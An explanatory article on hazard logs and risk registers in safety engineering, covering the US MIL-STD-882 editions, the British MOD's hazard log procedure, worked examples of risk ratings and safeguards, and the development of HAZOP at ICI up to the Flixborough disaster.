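# Risk registers and hazard logs: from aerospace and the process industries to AI systems

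## What a hazard log records

A hazard log is a list, kept up to date, of what could go wrong with a system. It records how bad and how likely each accident would be, what people have done to prevent it, and who accepted the remaining risk. Engineers keep such logs for weapons, aircraft, railways and chemical plants, ideally from the earliest design studies until the system goes out of service. Many organisations keep a similar document, the risk register, which has much the same columns but often lists cost overruns and late deliveries as well as injuries. The practice developed in US missile programmes and British chemical plants, and some companies that build AI systems now keep records of the same kind.

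The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, sets the rules for US military equipment. It remains in force, and *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) explains that an amendment of September 2023 brought civilian harm into its scope. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has its own procedure, *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), which covers accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have. The MOD concedes that some people find the name "hazard log" misleading, because the log also holds the safeguards, the risk estimates and the arguments for accepting the remaining risk.

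### Hazard, cause, accident and risk

A hazard log becomes muddled if its writers use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, as people do in everyday English. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and it exists even when nothing goes wrong. Compressed air in a steel vessel, for example, is a hazard for as long as it is there. An accident, which US military documents call a mishap, is the unplanned event that does the harm, such as the vessel bursting. A cause is a mechanism by which the hazard leads to the accident, such as a pressure regulator sticking open. Risk is a judgement about the accident, and the Department of Defense defines it as the accident's severity combined with its probability.

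Thacker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard, recommended including source, mechanism and outcome in a single hazard description. One of his examples is a cut (outcome) from unprotected skin (mechanism) meeting a sharp edge (source). Another is damage to a ship that hits a foreign object because of degraded vision, where he classes the degraded vision as the source. Another analyst could just as reasonably call the object in the water the source and the degraded vision the cause. The line between hazard and cause is therefore partly a convention, and two competent teams may draw it in different places.

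The distinction between a hazard's cause and its effect still matters, because a safeguard aimed at the cause generally makes the accident less likely, while one aimed at the effect makes it less severe. This is the working rule in the Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the local safety rules of a US Air Force test centre. Analysts there list each cause separately unless the same safeguards control several causes and the likelihood is the same. They may not use vague words such as "unsafe" to describe a hazard.

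An entry also records more than one estimate of the hazard's risk. The initial risk is the first assessment, made before the planned safeguards are in place, and it stays fixed as a baseline. The residual risk is what remains once they are in place. The Department of Defense has no field called residual risk and uses two others: the target risk, which is the level the programme manager plans to reach, and the event risk, which applies to one configuration of the equipment on one occasion, such as a flight test. Recording these separately helps prevent people from counting a planned safeguard, such as a relief valve, as protection before it is installed.

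The MOD requires its project teams to maintain a safety case, a convincing argument that a product is safe for a given use in a given environment. It treats the hazard log as the primary source for that argument. The log records which hazards the team found and how the team dealt with each, but no entry shows whether the system as a whole is acceptably safe.

### The fields of an entry

The Department of Defense requires every programme to record at least eight items: hazards, associated accidents, risk assessments, identified safeguards, selected safeguards, the status of each hazard, verification that the risk was reduced, and risk acceptances. Identified and selected safeguards are separate items, so a later reader can see which options the team rejected.

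A longer list, Task 106, binds a contractor only where the contract calls for it. Thacker compared it with the eight-item minimum. Only the longer list includes the cause of the hazard, the person who has to act and a running record of changes. On paper, at least, a programme could meet the minimum with a log that gives no causes and names nobody to act on the hazards.

The MOD suggests a log in five parts: an introduction to the system and its rating scheme, the accident data, the hazard data, a statement of the system's overall risk class, and a journal. Accidents and hazards have separate, cross-referenced records because one hazard can lead to several accidents and one accident can result from several hazards.

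| What the entry holds | Department of Defense, Task 106 | MOD, SMP11 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | System, subsystem, hardware or software version | System identifier; a unique reference for each hazard and each accident |
| Hazard and accident | Hazard, cause, effects, accident, operating mode | Description of the hazard; description of the accident; reference to the full accident sequence |
| Risk | Initial, target and event risk codes | Severity category, predicted probability, probability targets |
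| Safeguards | Measures identified and selected, traced to a version | Possible measures; action taken, or the reason for taking none |
| Proof | Method of verification and validation | References to design documents and analysis reports |
| People | Person and organisation that must act | An owner for each safeguard |
| Decision | Title and organisation of the accepting authority, date, location of the signed document | Formal acceptance, with the justification |
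| History | Log of every change to the record | Journal of entries, reports and committee minutes |

The row on people obscures a difference in ownership. Ordinary risk registers tend to give each entry one risk owner, but the MOD assigns an owner to each safeguard against a hazard. A hazard usually has several safeguards of different types, so nobody below the overall delegated authority is responsible for the whole hazard. A safeguard's owner might be the prime contractor for a design change, the training authority for a topic in a maintenance course, or the user for an operating procedure.

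### Open, closed and never deleted

Every entry starts as open. The MOD's *Hazard Log*, a shorter guide in the ministry's online toolkit, gives three examples of an entry's status: the record is new, its safeguards await confirmation, or the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the British test of whether those responsible have done enough. The MOD advises teams to leave a hazard open, and to treat any ALARP argument as provisional, until someone confirms that all the safeguards are complete. Its example is a safeguard that depends on an operating procedure that may not be written for a long time. Until the safeguards are confirmed complete, the equipment should not go into service or trials, though the ministry allows exceptions for military need under strict guidelines.

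Task 106 names a status field but lists no values for it. One consultancy glossary, Chambers' *Hazard Log*, uses "open", "in progress", "pending action by others" and "closed", with "closed" reserved for hazards whose safeguards someone has verified as both implemented and effective. By that definition, a closed hazard may still be present, as the air in the vessel is, but the work on it has ended.

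Teams also close entries for hazards that turned out not to matter. The MOD wants these marked "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the justification, and tells teams not to delete them. It explains that the log is the configuration control mechanism for the safety assessment, meaning the controlled record of what the assessment covered and what the team decided, when and why. If an entry were deleted, an engineer who later thought of the same hazard could not tell whether earlier colleagues had dismissed it for a good reason or had never thought of it. The original reason may also no longer apply, since a hazard that is not credible in one use of a machine can become credible in another.

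For the same reason, only one person, the hazard log administrator, may add, edit or close entries, though anyone else who needs the log can read it. The administrator answers to the contractor's project safety engineer or to the ministry's safety manager, and the log may pass from contractor to ministry when the equipment enters service. The MOD's *SMP11* (2007) repeats these rules in nearly the same words. The Department of Defense is less specific and asks that both contractor and government have access, with appropriate controls on the data.

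The MOD acknowledges that strict control has a drawback. If people enter badly defined hazards at the start, the audit trail that protects every entry also makes those hazards very difficult to reorganise later. The MOD advises agreeing the structure before anyone enters data.

### An illustration: a pressure vessel that could burst

The following entry is invented. It uses the US risk levels (High, Serious, Medium and Low) and British status marks.

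A team is designing the air supply for a test rig. A compressor fills a steel vessel rated for 10 bar, and a regulator should hold the pressure at 8 bar. The log administrator opens an entry stating that the regulator could stick open, letting the compressor overfill the vessel until it bursts and flying fragments kill someone. Corrosion could also burst the vessel by thinning the wall until it fails at normal pressure. The administrator records that cause on a separate line with its own safeguard, regular inspection, because preventing overfilling would not keep a thinned wall from failing.

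The team then gives the risk its first rating. It rates the severity as catastrophic because a burst could kill. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex insists that a likelihood is meaningless without a period of exposure, so the team uses the vessel's planned life of twenty years. Regulators of this type have stuck before, so the team rates the likelihood as "occasional", meaning that the accident is likely to occur sometime in that life. On the US risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, this combination is rated High.

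The Department of Defense ranks safeguards by effectiveness, with removing the hazard through design first, engineered devices above warnings, and signs, procedures and training last. The rig cannot work without compressed air, so the team records two options, a warning light and a relief valve, and selects the valve, which opens by itself at 10 bar. The target is a likelihood of "remote", which would bring the risk to Serious. The severity stays the same because the valve makes a burst less likely but does not protect a person standing next to one. The team names a design engineer as the valve's owner and changes the status to awaiting confirmation.

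In September technicians lock the regulator open and run the compressor at its full output of 4 cubic metres a minute. Because the valve is still unproven, they work from behind a blast wall and under a separate acceptance of the event risk. The pressure peaks at 10.5 bar, below the design limit of 11 bar for a short surge. The administrator records the test report number, the valve's part number and the compressor model in the log. Using this evidence, the team rates the hazard a second time, as catastrophic in severity and remote in probability, which makes the risk Serious.

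A named person must now accept that risk. Under the US standard, they must do so before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard, and a representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Both people sign, and the entry records their titles, the date, where the signed document is kept and why a second valve was not fitted. The administrator then marks the entry closed. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the approval would also expire. The complex uses its own risk levels, and approvals last one year for High, two for Medium and three for Low. It counts the standard's Serious as Medium, so this approval would last two years. The complex does not send an analysis forward for review if it still shows a High risk to people after all safeguards.

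Eighteen months later the workshop replaces the compressor with a model that delivers 6 cubic metres a minute. The vessel, regulator and valve are unchanged, but the test showed only that the valve could handle 4. A safety engineer reviewing the change sees that the entry lists the old compressor model and asks the administrator to reopen it. The team puts the likelihood back to occasional and the risk back to High, which the existing signature does not cover. The rig stands idle until a larger valve passes the same test at the higher flow and the authority and the users' representative sign again. The earlier test, closure and signatures stay in the log with their dates.

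The entry was reopened only because the safety engineer heard about the compressor. The Department of Defense requires a new risk acceptance whenever a known hazard turns out to be riskier than people thought. It also requires procedures for telling the staff who manage risk about changes in hardware, software, users or missions, for instance by including those staff in the process that approves changes. The MOD wants an update after a relevant incident, new information or a change that reveals a hazard. Without such procedures, an entry that was filled in correctly can stay closed even though it is now wrong.

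### What people use the record for

Most of the people who designed the air supply will have left before the vessel is scrapped. The MOD calls the log a prime source of corporate knowledge and keeps it after a project ends so that similar projects can use it. Similarly, when a contract requires a preliminary hazard list, the US Department of Defense has contractors review the hazard tracking systems of comparable and earlier equipment.

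Project teams use the log from week to week to assign work. A project safety committee reviews the outstanding entries to check that the owners of safeguards have done what they took on. For this review, the MOD wants reports from the log to separate safeguards already in place from those the team is only considering or planning. The person who signs for a risk needs the same distinction. For the vessel, the signatory relies on a test report, a part number and a flow rate, all of which another engineer can check.

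After an accident, investigators and perhaps lawyers read the log. US programme offices must give the investigators of serious accidents an analysis of the hazards that contributed. The MOD warns its teams that the log could come up in legal proceedings, so the records should be accurate, attributable, up to date and complete. If the larger compressor had been installed without review and the vessel had burst, the entry would have shown that the team knew of the hazard, that the valve had passed its test at 4 cubic metres a minute, and that nobody had reopened the entry when the flow went up by half.

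## US missiles and military aircraft, 1949 to 2012

In the first decades of aviation, engineers mostly learned about a hazard from the accident it caused. They flew an aircraft until something broke, worked out the cause from the wreckage, changed the design and flew again. Safety engineers later called this "fly-fix-fly". Many crews died, but the method worked to some extent. A crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine, and a manufacturer that built hundreds of one type of aircraft could learn from many flights.

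Engineers could not wait for a nuclear warhead to detonate, or a missile to launch itself, before correcting the design. A missile would stand ready for years and fly at most once, so it would never build up the flying hours that reveal an aircraft's faults. It also had no pilot to notice something odd and land early. The early liquid-fuelled missiles were dangerous even without a nuclear explosion. In 1963 and 1964, four Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos while crews practised loading propellant. Engineers needed to find such hazards in the design, before the equipment was built.

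### FMEA, Minuteman and the first safety specifications

A US military procedure of November 1949, MIL-P-1629, set out failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists every component, writes down each way it can fail, and traces the effects of each failure, first on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system. They then rank the failures by their effect on the mission and on the safety of people and equipment. NASA later drew its critical items list from FMEA tables.

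A relay in a missile's launch circuit can stick open, which blocks the launch command and keeps the missile in its silo, or weld shut, which may send a launch command that nobody gave. The table lists these failures in separate rows because the first is mainly a reliability problem, while the second could start a war.

FMEA is thorough about single parts but weak on combinations, since each row normally assumes that one part fails and everything else works. Because it starts from failures, it can also miss harm that equipment causes when every part is working. To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as an unauthorised launch, and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s while studying the launch control system of Minuteman, the solid-fuelled missile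 that replaced Atlas.

On Minuteman, the Air Force also began to write safety analysis into its contracts. In 1962 its Ballistic Systems Division issued a safety engineering document for ballistic missiles, BSD Exhibit 62-41. In September 1963 the Air Force extended the approach beyond missiles with MIL-S-38130, a general specification for the safety engineering of its systems. The Department of Defense followed in July 1969 with MIL-STD-882, which applied to all the services. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) describes it as the department's first system safety standard and notes that it made system safety programmes mandatory.

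### MIL-STD-882 from 1969 to 2000

Historians of the standard generally say the 1969 edition had categories for severity but none for probability. The second edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), had both. Its four severity categories already had their modern names, from "catastrophic", which meant death or loss of the system, down to "negligible". Its six probability levels, from "frequent" to "impossible", were expressed in words. The department also required contractors to go beyond FMEA by considering simultaneous failures and cases where the normal operation of one subsystem made another less safe.

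The 1977 definition of a hazard was narrower than today's. The department counted fuel in the wrong place as a hazard, but not the fuel itself. Compressed air inside an intact vessel would not have been a hazard under that definition either.

This edition has no risk matrix, but as an example of how to rank hazards, the department suggested assigning numbers to the severity category and probability level and combining them mathematically. The edition also has no hazard log, though it required "closed-loop procedures" to ensure that contractors resolved every hazard promptly. The department did not specify which official accepts a risk. A contractor who could not control a catastrophic or critical hazard had to present the alternatives immediately to the "managing activity", which normally meant the government office buying the system.

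The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), the fourth edition of the standard, includes the matrix, the log and the table of accepting officials. All three entered the standard after June 1977 and no later than January 1993. The third edition, dated March 1984, is the most likely place for at least some of them to have first appeared.

The department had also changed the probability levels. It had dropped "impossible", which left five levels, and redefined "remote". In 1977 a "remote" hazard was one so unlikely that people could assume it would never happen. By 1993 "improbable" had that meaning, and "remote" meant unlikely but possible. An engineer who copied the word "remote" from a 1970s analysis into a 1990s log would have made the hazard look more likely than the original analyst thought it was.

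Each entry in the 1993 hazard log stayed open until the managing activity signed to accept the risk. If a contract cited the standard without choosing among its tasks, the contractor had to log every hazard initially classed as catastrophic, critical or marginal. The contractor also had to telephone the government's safety representative within one working day of finding that a hazard's severity or probability had changed by one level.

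The first of two example matrices set the boundaries between probability levels at one in 10, one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in a million, and sorted the combinations of severity and probability into four groups, from "unacceptable" to "acceptable without review". The second gave each of the twenty combinations its own rank, from 1 (worst) to 20 (mildest). The Department of Defense admitted that it had assigned these ranks "somewhat arbitrarily". It wanted to avoid the ties that come from multiplying scores, because 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 all make 12 and the product doesn't show which hazard is most severe. This was a fair objection to the kind of arithmetic the department itself had suggested in 1977.

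The two example matrices conflicted. A critical accident of remote probability was "undesirable" on the first, so it required a government decision. On the second it ranked tenth and was acceptable after review. The department presented both as examples that would not fit every programme, so two programmes could follow the same edition and treat the same hazard differently.

Another example table assigned each risk level to an official for approval. High risks went to the service acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole military service. Medium risks went to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and low risks went to the programme manager. The department told managers that greater risks should generally need higher approval, and that they had to justify the higher risks to these officials, not to the safety staff.

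It also bluntly described contractors' motives to managers. Contractors want to avoid flagrant hazards that could sink the programme or make them liable for an accident. But they generally profit from hazards that creep into a design, because the government pays for each later correction as an engineering change. Changes marked "Safety" are the hardest to refuse. Opening a hazard log only after the design has settled therefore benefits the contractor financially more than the government.

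The matrix did not suit software, because the department thought it difficult at best to determine the probability that a single software function would fail, and impossible to base the figure on historical data. For a first assessment, the department replaced probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. The scale ran from software that acts on its own, where nobody can intervene, to software that neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies safety-critical information. A bad score meant that the software needed more analysis and testing, not that the design was unacceptable.

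The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the fifth edition, came out of acquisition reform and dropped the detailed task descriptions. Smith and Forbes, in a 2009 talk on the next revision, explained that the department had to make the document a performance-based standard to keep it. The 2000 edition kept the duty to track hazards throughout the life of the system and added dollar limits to the severity categories, which had none in the 1993 table. It also kept the numerical probability bounds from the first matrix of 1993.

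The 2000 edition's verbal definitions of probability levels conflicted with its numbers. It defined a "probable" accident as one that would occur several times in the life of an item, but put the probability of its occurring in that life below one in ten. An analyst who went by the words would therefore choose a different level from one who went by the number.

The department kept the matrix's ranking from 1 to 20 and the same cut-off points, but changed the labels. Ranks 1 to 5, labelled "unacceptable" in 1993, became "High" in 2000, and the component acquisition executive, the equivalent senior official, could accept them. Some risks also moved down to less senior officials. A catastrophic accident of remote probability went to the acquisition executive in the 1993 example and to the programme executive officer in the 2000 one. A catastrophic accident rated improbable went to the programme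 executive officer in the 1993 example and to the programme manager in the 2000 one. Both tables were only examples, so actual programmes may have done otherwise.

The meaning of severity also changed. In 1977 analysts rated the worst potential consequence of a hazard. In 1993 they rated the worst credible accident, and in 2000 the "most reasonable credible" one. A fall from a low maintenance stand can kill, so the 1977 wording suggests a rating of catastrophic, but an analyst in 2000 could reasonably have based the rating on a broken leg.

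### The 2012 tables

Smith and Forbes described the planned revision as an evolutionary change to the 2000 edition. The revision appeared in May 2012 as the sixth edition, MIL-STD-882E. The Department of Defense brought back the task descriptions and moved the assessment of software from an appendix into the mandatory part of the standard. Programmes now had to use the department's severity categories, probability levels and matrix unless they obtained formal approval for alternatives, and they had to derive any alternatives from the department's tables.

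An accident belongs in a severity category if it could meet any one of the criteria in that category's row. The last column shows the limits from the year 2000 for comparison.

| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental impact | Loss, 2012 | Loss, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more | Over $1 million |
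| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million | $200,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Marginal | One or more lost work days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million | $10,000 to $200,000 |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 | $2,000 to $10,000 |

A $5 million loss in which nobody was hurt was therefore classed as catastrophic in 2000 but only as critical in 2012. If its probability was rated occasional, its risk level fell from High to Serious with no change to the equipment.

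The probability levels come in two versions, one for a single item and one for a whole fleet. The numerical bounds are an example from an optional appendix, though the main text also describes "improbable" as generally less than one in a million.

| Probability | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Example bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
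| B Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that people can assume it will not happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in a million |
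| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

To use the numerical probability bands, a team must choose a unit of exposure. In 2000 the department used the life of one item. In 2012 it let programmes choose, and its examples included flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and years of service. It required programmes to record their numerical definitions, because the same risk can fall into different bands when measured in different units. If a fault destroys an aircraft once in every 10,000 flight hours and each aircraft flies for 5,000 hours, the accident is "remote" per flight hour, but its probability over the life of one aircraft is about 40 per cent, which is "frequent". The remote band also covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, while the occasional and probable bands each cover a tenfold range, and wide bands cause further ranking errors.

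The "Eliminated" level did not exist in 2000, although it resembles the "impossible" of 1977. The department reserves it for hazards that are no longer present, and says that no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can reduce an accident's probability to that level.

The matrix combines the two scales. A risk assessment code such as 1C gives the severity first and the probability second.

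| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

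Apart from the bottom row, every cell in the 2012 matrix has the same level as in 2000, and the boundaries between levels match those of the second example matrix of 1993. The department removed the ranks from 1 to 20 but kept the groups it had made from them. The mandatory 2012 matrix therefore comes directly from an optional example whose ranks the 1993 text described as somewhat arbitrary.

The standard has been amended once since. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry for the standard, lists Change 1 of 27 September 2023 as the active and most current version. Hales (2023), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E*, connects the amendment to the department's action plan on civilian harm. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, reproduces the scope text from Change 1, which refers readers to a series of instructions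 for the officials who accept risks, where the 2012 text named only one. Slides from a 2024 conference of NDIA, a defence industry association, describe a joint working group that reviews the standard and considers whether non-government standards would meet the department's needs.

### Choosing a safeguard and finding out who signs

This invented example shows how a team might work down the department's ranking of safeguards. An aircraft carries rockets in a launcher under its wing. While the ground crew load the launcher, a fault in the firing circuit could ignite a rocket motor and kill anyone standing behind it.

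The team should first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. A weapon without a rocket motor would do that, but it could not carry out the mission. The second choice is to change the design so that the accident is less likely or less severe, for instance by using an igniter that needs a much larger current. The team finds that no such igniter fits the rockets already in stock. The third choice is an engineered feature or device that interrupts the sequence of events leading to the accident, such as an interlock, a switch that disconnects the firing circuit whenever the aircraft's weight is on its wheels.

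Warning devices, such as a lamp that lights when there is voltage on the circuit, rank below these. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, for example a checklist that tells the crew to stay out of the line of fire. Both rank lower because they depend on people. Someone must see the lamp and react in time, and someone must follow the checklist at every loading, including hurried ones at night. The interlock, provided that it is in working order, works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

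This order has changed little. It had four steps in 1977, and in 2012 the Department of Defense split the first into designs that remove a hazard and designs that only reduce the risk. The rule against relying on the weakest measures has softened, however. In 1993 a contractor needed a specific waiver before using a warning or other written advice as the only protection against a catastrophic or critical hazard. In the 2000 edition the department told programmes to "avoid" doing so, and in the 2012 edition it said they "should" avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

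The team chooses the interlock. The team measures probability over the life of one launcher and estimates that, without it, the chance of a motor igniting during loading is 3 in 1,000. This probability is occasional and the severity is catastrophic, so the code is 1C and the risk is High. If the interlock fails to disconnect the circuit once in 5,000 times, the chance falls to 6 in 10 million. That is improbable, so the code becomes 1E and the risk is Medium. An interlock that fails once in 100 times would leave a chance of 3 in 100,000, which is remote, so the code would be 1D and the risk Serious.

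The severity is catastrophic in all three cases because the interlock, like the relief valve on the pressure vessel, makes the accident less likely without making it less deadly. Even if a machine loaded the rockets with nobody nearby, an accident that could burn out a $10 million aircraft would still be catastrophic on the financial criterion alone. The team also cannot call the hazard eliminated, because the motor and the firing circuit are still there.

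Which official must sign depends on the risk level the team reports. In the 2000 edition's example, the component acquisition executive signs for High risks, the programme executive officer for Serious risks and the programme manager for Medium risks, while Low risks are handled "as directed". In 2012 the department left the choice of official to a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02, which followed the same pattern but also assigned Low risks to the programme manager.

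| Result for the rocket launcher | Code and risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative formally concur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | 1C, High | Component acquisition executive | Yes |
| Interlock that fails once in 100 | 1D, Serious | Programme executive officer | Yes |
| Interlock that fails once in 5,000 | 1E, Medium | Programme manager | No |

With the better interlock, the decision is made within the programme. The programme manager who signs is also responsible for cost and schedule, and a second interlock would add to both. The estimate of one failure in 5,000 therefore deserves close scrutiny, because it determines whether anyone more senior has to look at the risk.

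Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the fault in the firing circuit and the failure of the interlock are independent. If the wires for both run through the same bundle, one chafed cable might energise the circuit and disable the interlock at the same time, and the true probability could be far above 6 in 10 million.

The 2000 edition also includes an optional test, which programme managers could write into a contract, based on counting failures rather than estimating probabilities. No single component failure, human error or common cause may be able to produce a catastrophic or critical accident. For safety-critical command and control functions, such an accident must require at least three independent failures. If firing a rocket counts as such a function, the launcher does not pass, because two failures, a fault in the firing circuit and a failed interlock, are enough to cause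 an accident. Under the matrix, the same design has a Medium rating, and the programme manager may accept it.

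## Chemical plants, offshore platforms and power stations, 1963 to 2014

In the 1960s British chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They started from the fluid in a pipe and asked what would happen if there were too much of it, or none, or if it ran backwards, whereas US missile engineers using FMEA had started from a failed part. HAZOP became a standard way of finding the hazards of a chemical plant, but it gives no probabilities. The nuclear and chemical industries had to find other ways to estimate how often an accident would happen and to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

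### HAZOP at ICI

In the 1960s, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company, built much bigger plants than before, and some of them ran badly. Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) describes a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of starting it up. The name HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability", includes "operability" because ICI wanted plants that worked and did not injure people.

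According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, an entry in the MOD's safety toolkit, ICI concluded that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team. It sought help from its specialists in method study, the factory practice of breaking a job into steps and questioning each one. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, credits the first recognisable HAZOP to Ken Gee, a production manager, who applied a technique for questioning management decisions to the design of a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people spent three days a week for four months studying how the process could depart from its design and what would follow.

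Trevor Kletz, later ICI's technical safety adviser, dated the phenol study to 1963, while Crawley dates it to 1964. Kletz was running other plants at the time and took up the method afterwards, though people often credit him with inventing it. Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led the first trial of the fully developed version in 1968, on the boiler plant for an olefines unit. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* records that H. G. Lawley first published the method in 1974.

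A HAZOP team works from a drawing that shows every vessel, pipe, valve and instrument. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend five to eight people, including the designers and preferably the person who will run the plant, with a chair who is independent of the operator. A designer explains what one pipe is for and how it should behave. The chair then goes through a list of guide words. The classic seven are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". A guide word combined with a quantity such as flow or temperature gives a deviation, so "more" and "flow" give too much flow. The team asks what could cause each deviation, what it would lead to, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. After the last guide word, the chair marks the pipe as finished and moves to the next.

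The main aim of the meeting is to find problems. A named person solves each one afterwards, because the team would never get through the drawing if it stopped to redesign a valve. The work is slow and repetitive, so the department advises half-day sessions. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can overcome a team in less than five minutes, and that it is then futile to continue.

### One row of the worksheet

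In a simple example from ASEMS Online, a tanker pumps fuel oil to a ship through a hose at 500 litres a minute. One row of the team's worksheet covers fuel flowing the wrong way. Unlike the New South Wales form, the worksheet has no column for the person responsible, so the last line here is invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guide word | Reverse |
| Deviation | Fuel flows back out of the ship's pipework |
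| Cause | Siphoning when someone disconnects the hose at the ship |
| Consequence | Fuel spills on the ship and perhaps into the sea, with a risk of fire |
| Safeguard | The operator closes a manual valve before disconnecting the hose |
| Action | Install a non-return valve in the line to the ship's tank |
| Person responsible | The ship's marine engineer |

A non-return valve lets fuel flow in only one direction and, like the interlock on the rocket launcher, works even if nobody is paying attention. It can still stick, so the crew should keep closing the manual valve.

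The row could be copied almost unchanged into a hazard log. It would supply the cause, the accident, the safeguards and an owner, but someone would still have to add a severity, a likelihood, a status and a signature.

Recording safeguards matters even where the team decides to do nothing more. The New South Wales Department of Planning allows teams to write down only the problems they find, but wants safeguards kept on record so that nobody later removes one through ignorance. Yet its own sample study, of a fictional refinery that distils waste kerosene, leaves the safeguard column blank in all fifteen rows. The row on high pressure mentions under "consequence" that the condenser's vent will act as a relief device. An engineer who read only the safeguard entries would not learn that the vent protects the distillation column from overpressure.

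The same specimen has thirteen recommendations. The team sent five of them for further analysis, including a backup supply of cooling water for the condenser. The analysts found the backup supply unjustified because rearranging the existing water lines and fitting a temperature sensor on the vent would be enough. The minute sheet still lists it, so readers also need to see the later decision.

There is some evidence that the method worked at ICI. Flavell-While reports that between 1968 and 1982 the company's deaths fell from seven to 2.5 per 100 million working hours, which is roughly the combined careers of a thousand people. Accidents in the chemical process itself caused four of the seven deaths at the start and almost none at the end. But the method's effect is hard to separate from that of everything else ICI was doing. In those years Kletz was also circulating accident reports to thousands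 of readers, leading weekly discussions of incidents and setting numerical safety targets.

Crawley gives more specific cases. In 1984 a HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde platform in the North Sea found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal of the degasser, a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, so the engineers made the seal deeper. The rig Deepwater Horizon, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had an off-the-shelf degasser, and gas did blow out its seal. Crawley also describes a water tank that collapsed on another platform because water had collected in its vent line and stopped air from getting in. A HAZOP after the accident found the cause when one guide word prompted a team member to think aloud. Crawley doubts that a HAZOP beforehand would have found it.

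### What Flixborough changed

Nypro's works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, made caprolactam, the raw material for nylon 6. From 1972 its process circulated cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a row of six reactors at 155°C, about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point. At the end of March 1974 the staff found a crack in the fifth reactor that was 1.8 metres long and went right through the wall (Turney, *Flixborough*, 2014). They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a pipe that rested on scaffolding, with flexible bellows at each end. They made no engineering drawings or calculations, and did not pressure-test the pipe before restarting.

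On 1 June the bellows and pipe gave way. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* puts the release at 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane, which vaporised at once, drifted to a fired heater and exploded. The Department of Employment's official report, *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), recorded 28 deaths, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been on site if it had not been a Saturday.

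The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early that year and Nypro had not replaced him. An electrical engineer was coordinating the department. The court of inquiry found that he was not qualified to do so and that nobody on site had the mechanical training and authority to deal with a novel engineering problem. At the meeting where they approved the bypass, the managers treated it as a routine plumbing job.

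The court considered the original plant well designed and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". A hazard log that was accurate for that plant in March could have been badly wrong by April, just as the pressure vessel's entry became wrong when the workshop replaced the compressor.

The most direct lesson was therefore to control modifications. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, notes that few people appreciated this idea in 1974. The court recommended that companies design, build and test any modification to the same standard as the original plant. The first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a journal founded in the months after the explosion, went further, calling for a HAZOP of every change to equipment, materials or procedures, however minor.

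Turney believes that such a system, combined with the court's engineering standards, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. Someone would at least have had to examine the pipe. But a guide word such as "more pressure" only helps if someone taking part in the review knows that bellows of this kind cannot take a sideways force, and the one person likely to know had resigned. Turney concedes that even modern procedures would not necessarily require a review after that person's resignation, which nobody at Nypro had planned.

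HAZOP spread quickly. Shortly after the explosion, the Institution of Chemical Engineers ran its first course for people outside ICI, with ICI tutors, and SCI reports that it was fully booked. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977. Companies also began to build or rebuild control rooms to withstand a blast.

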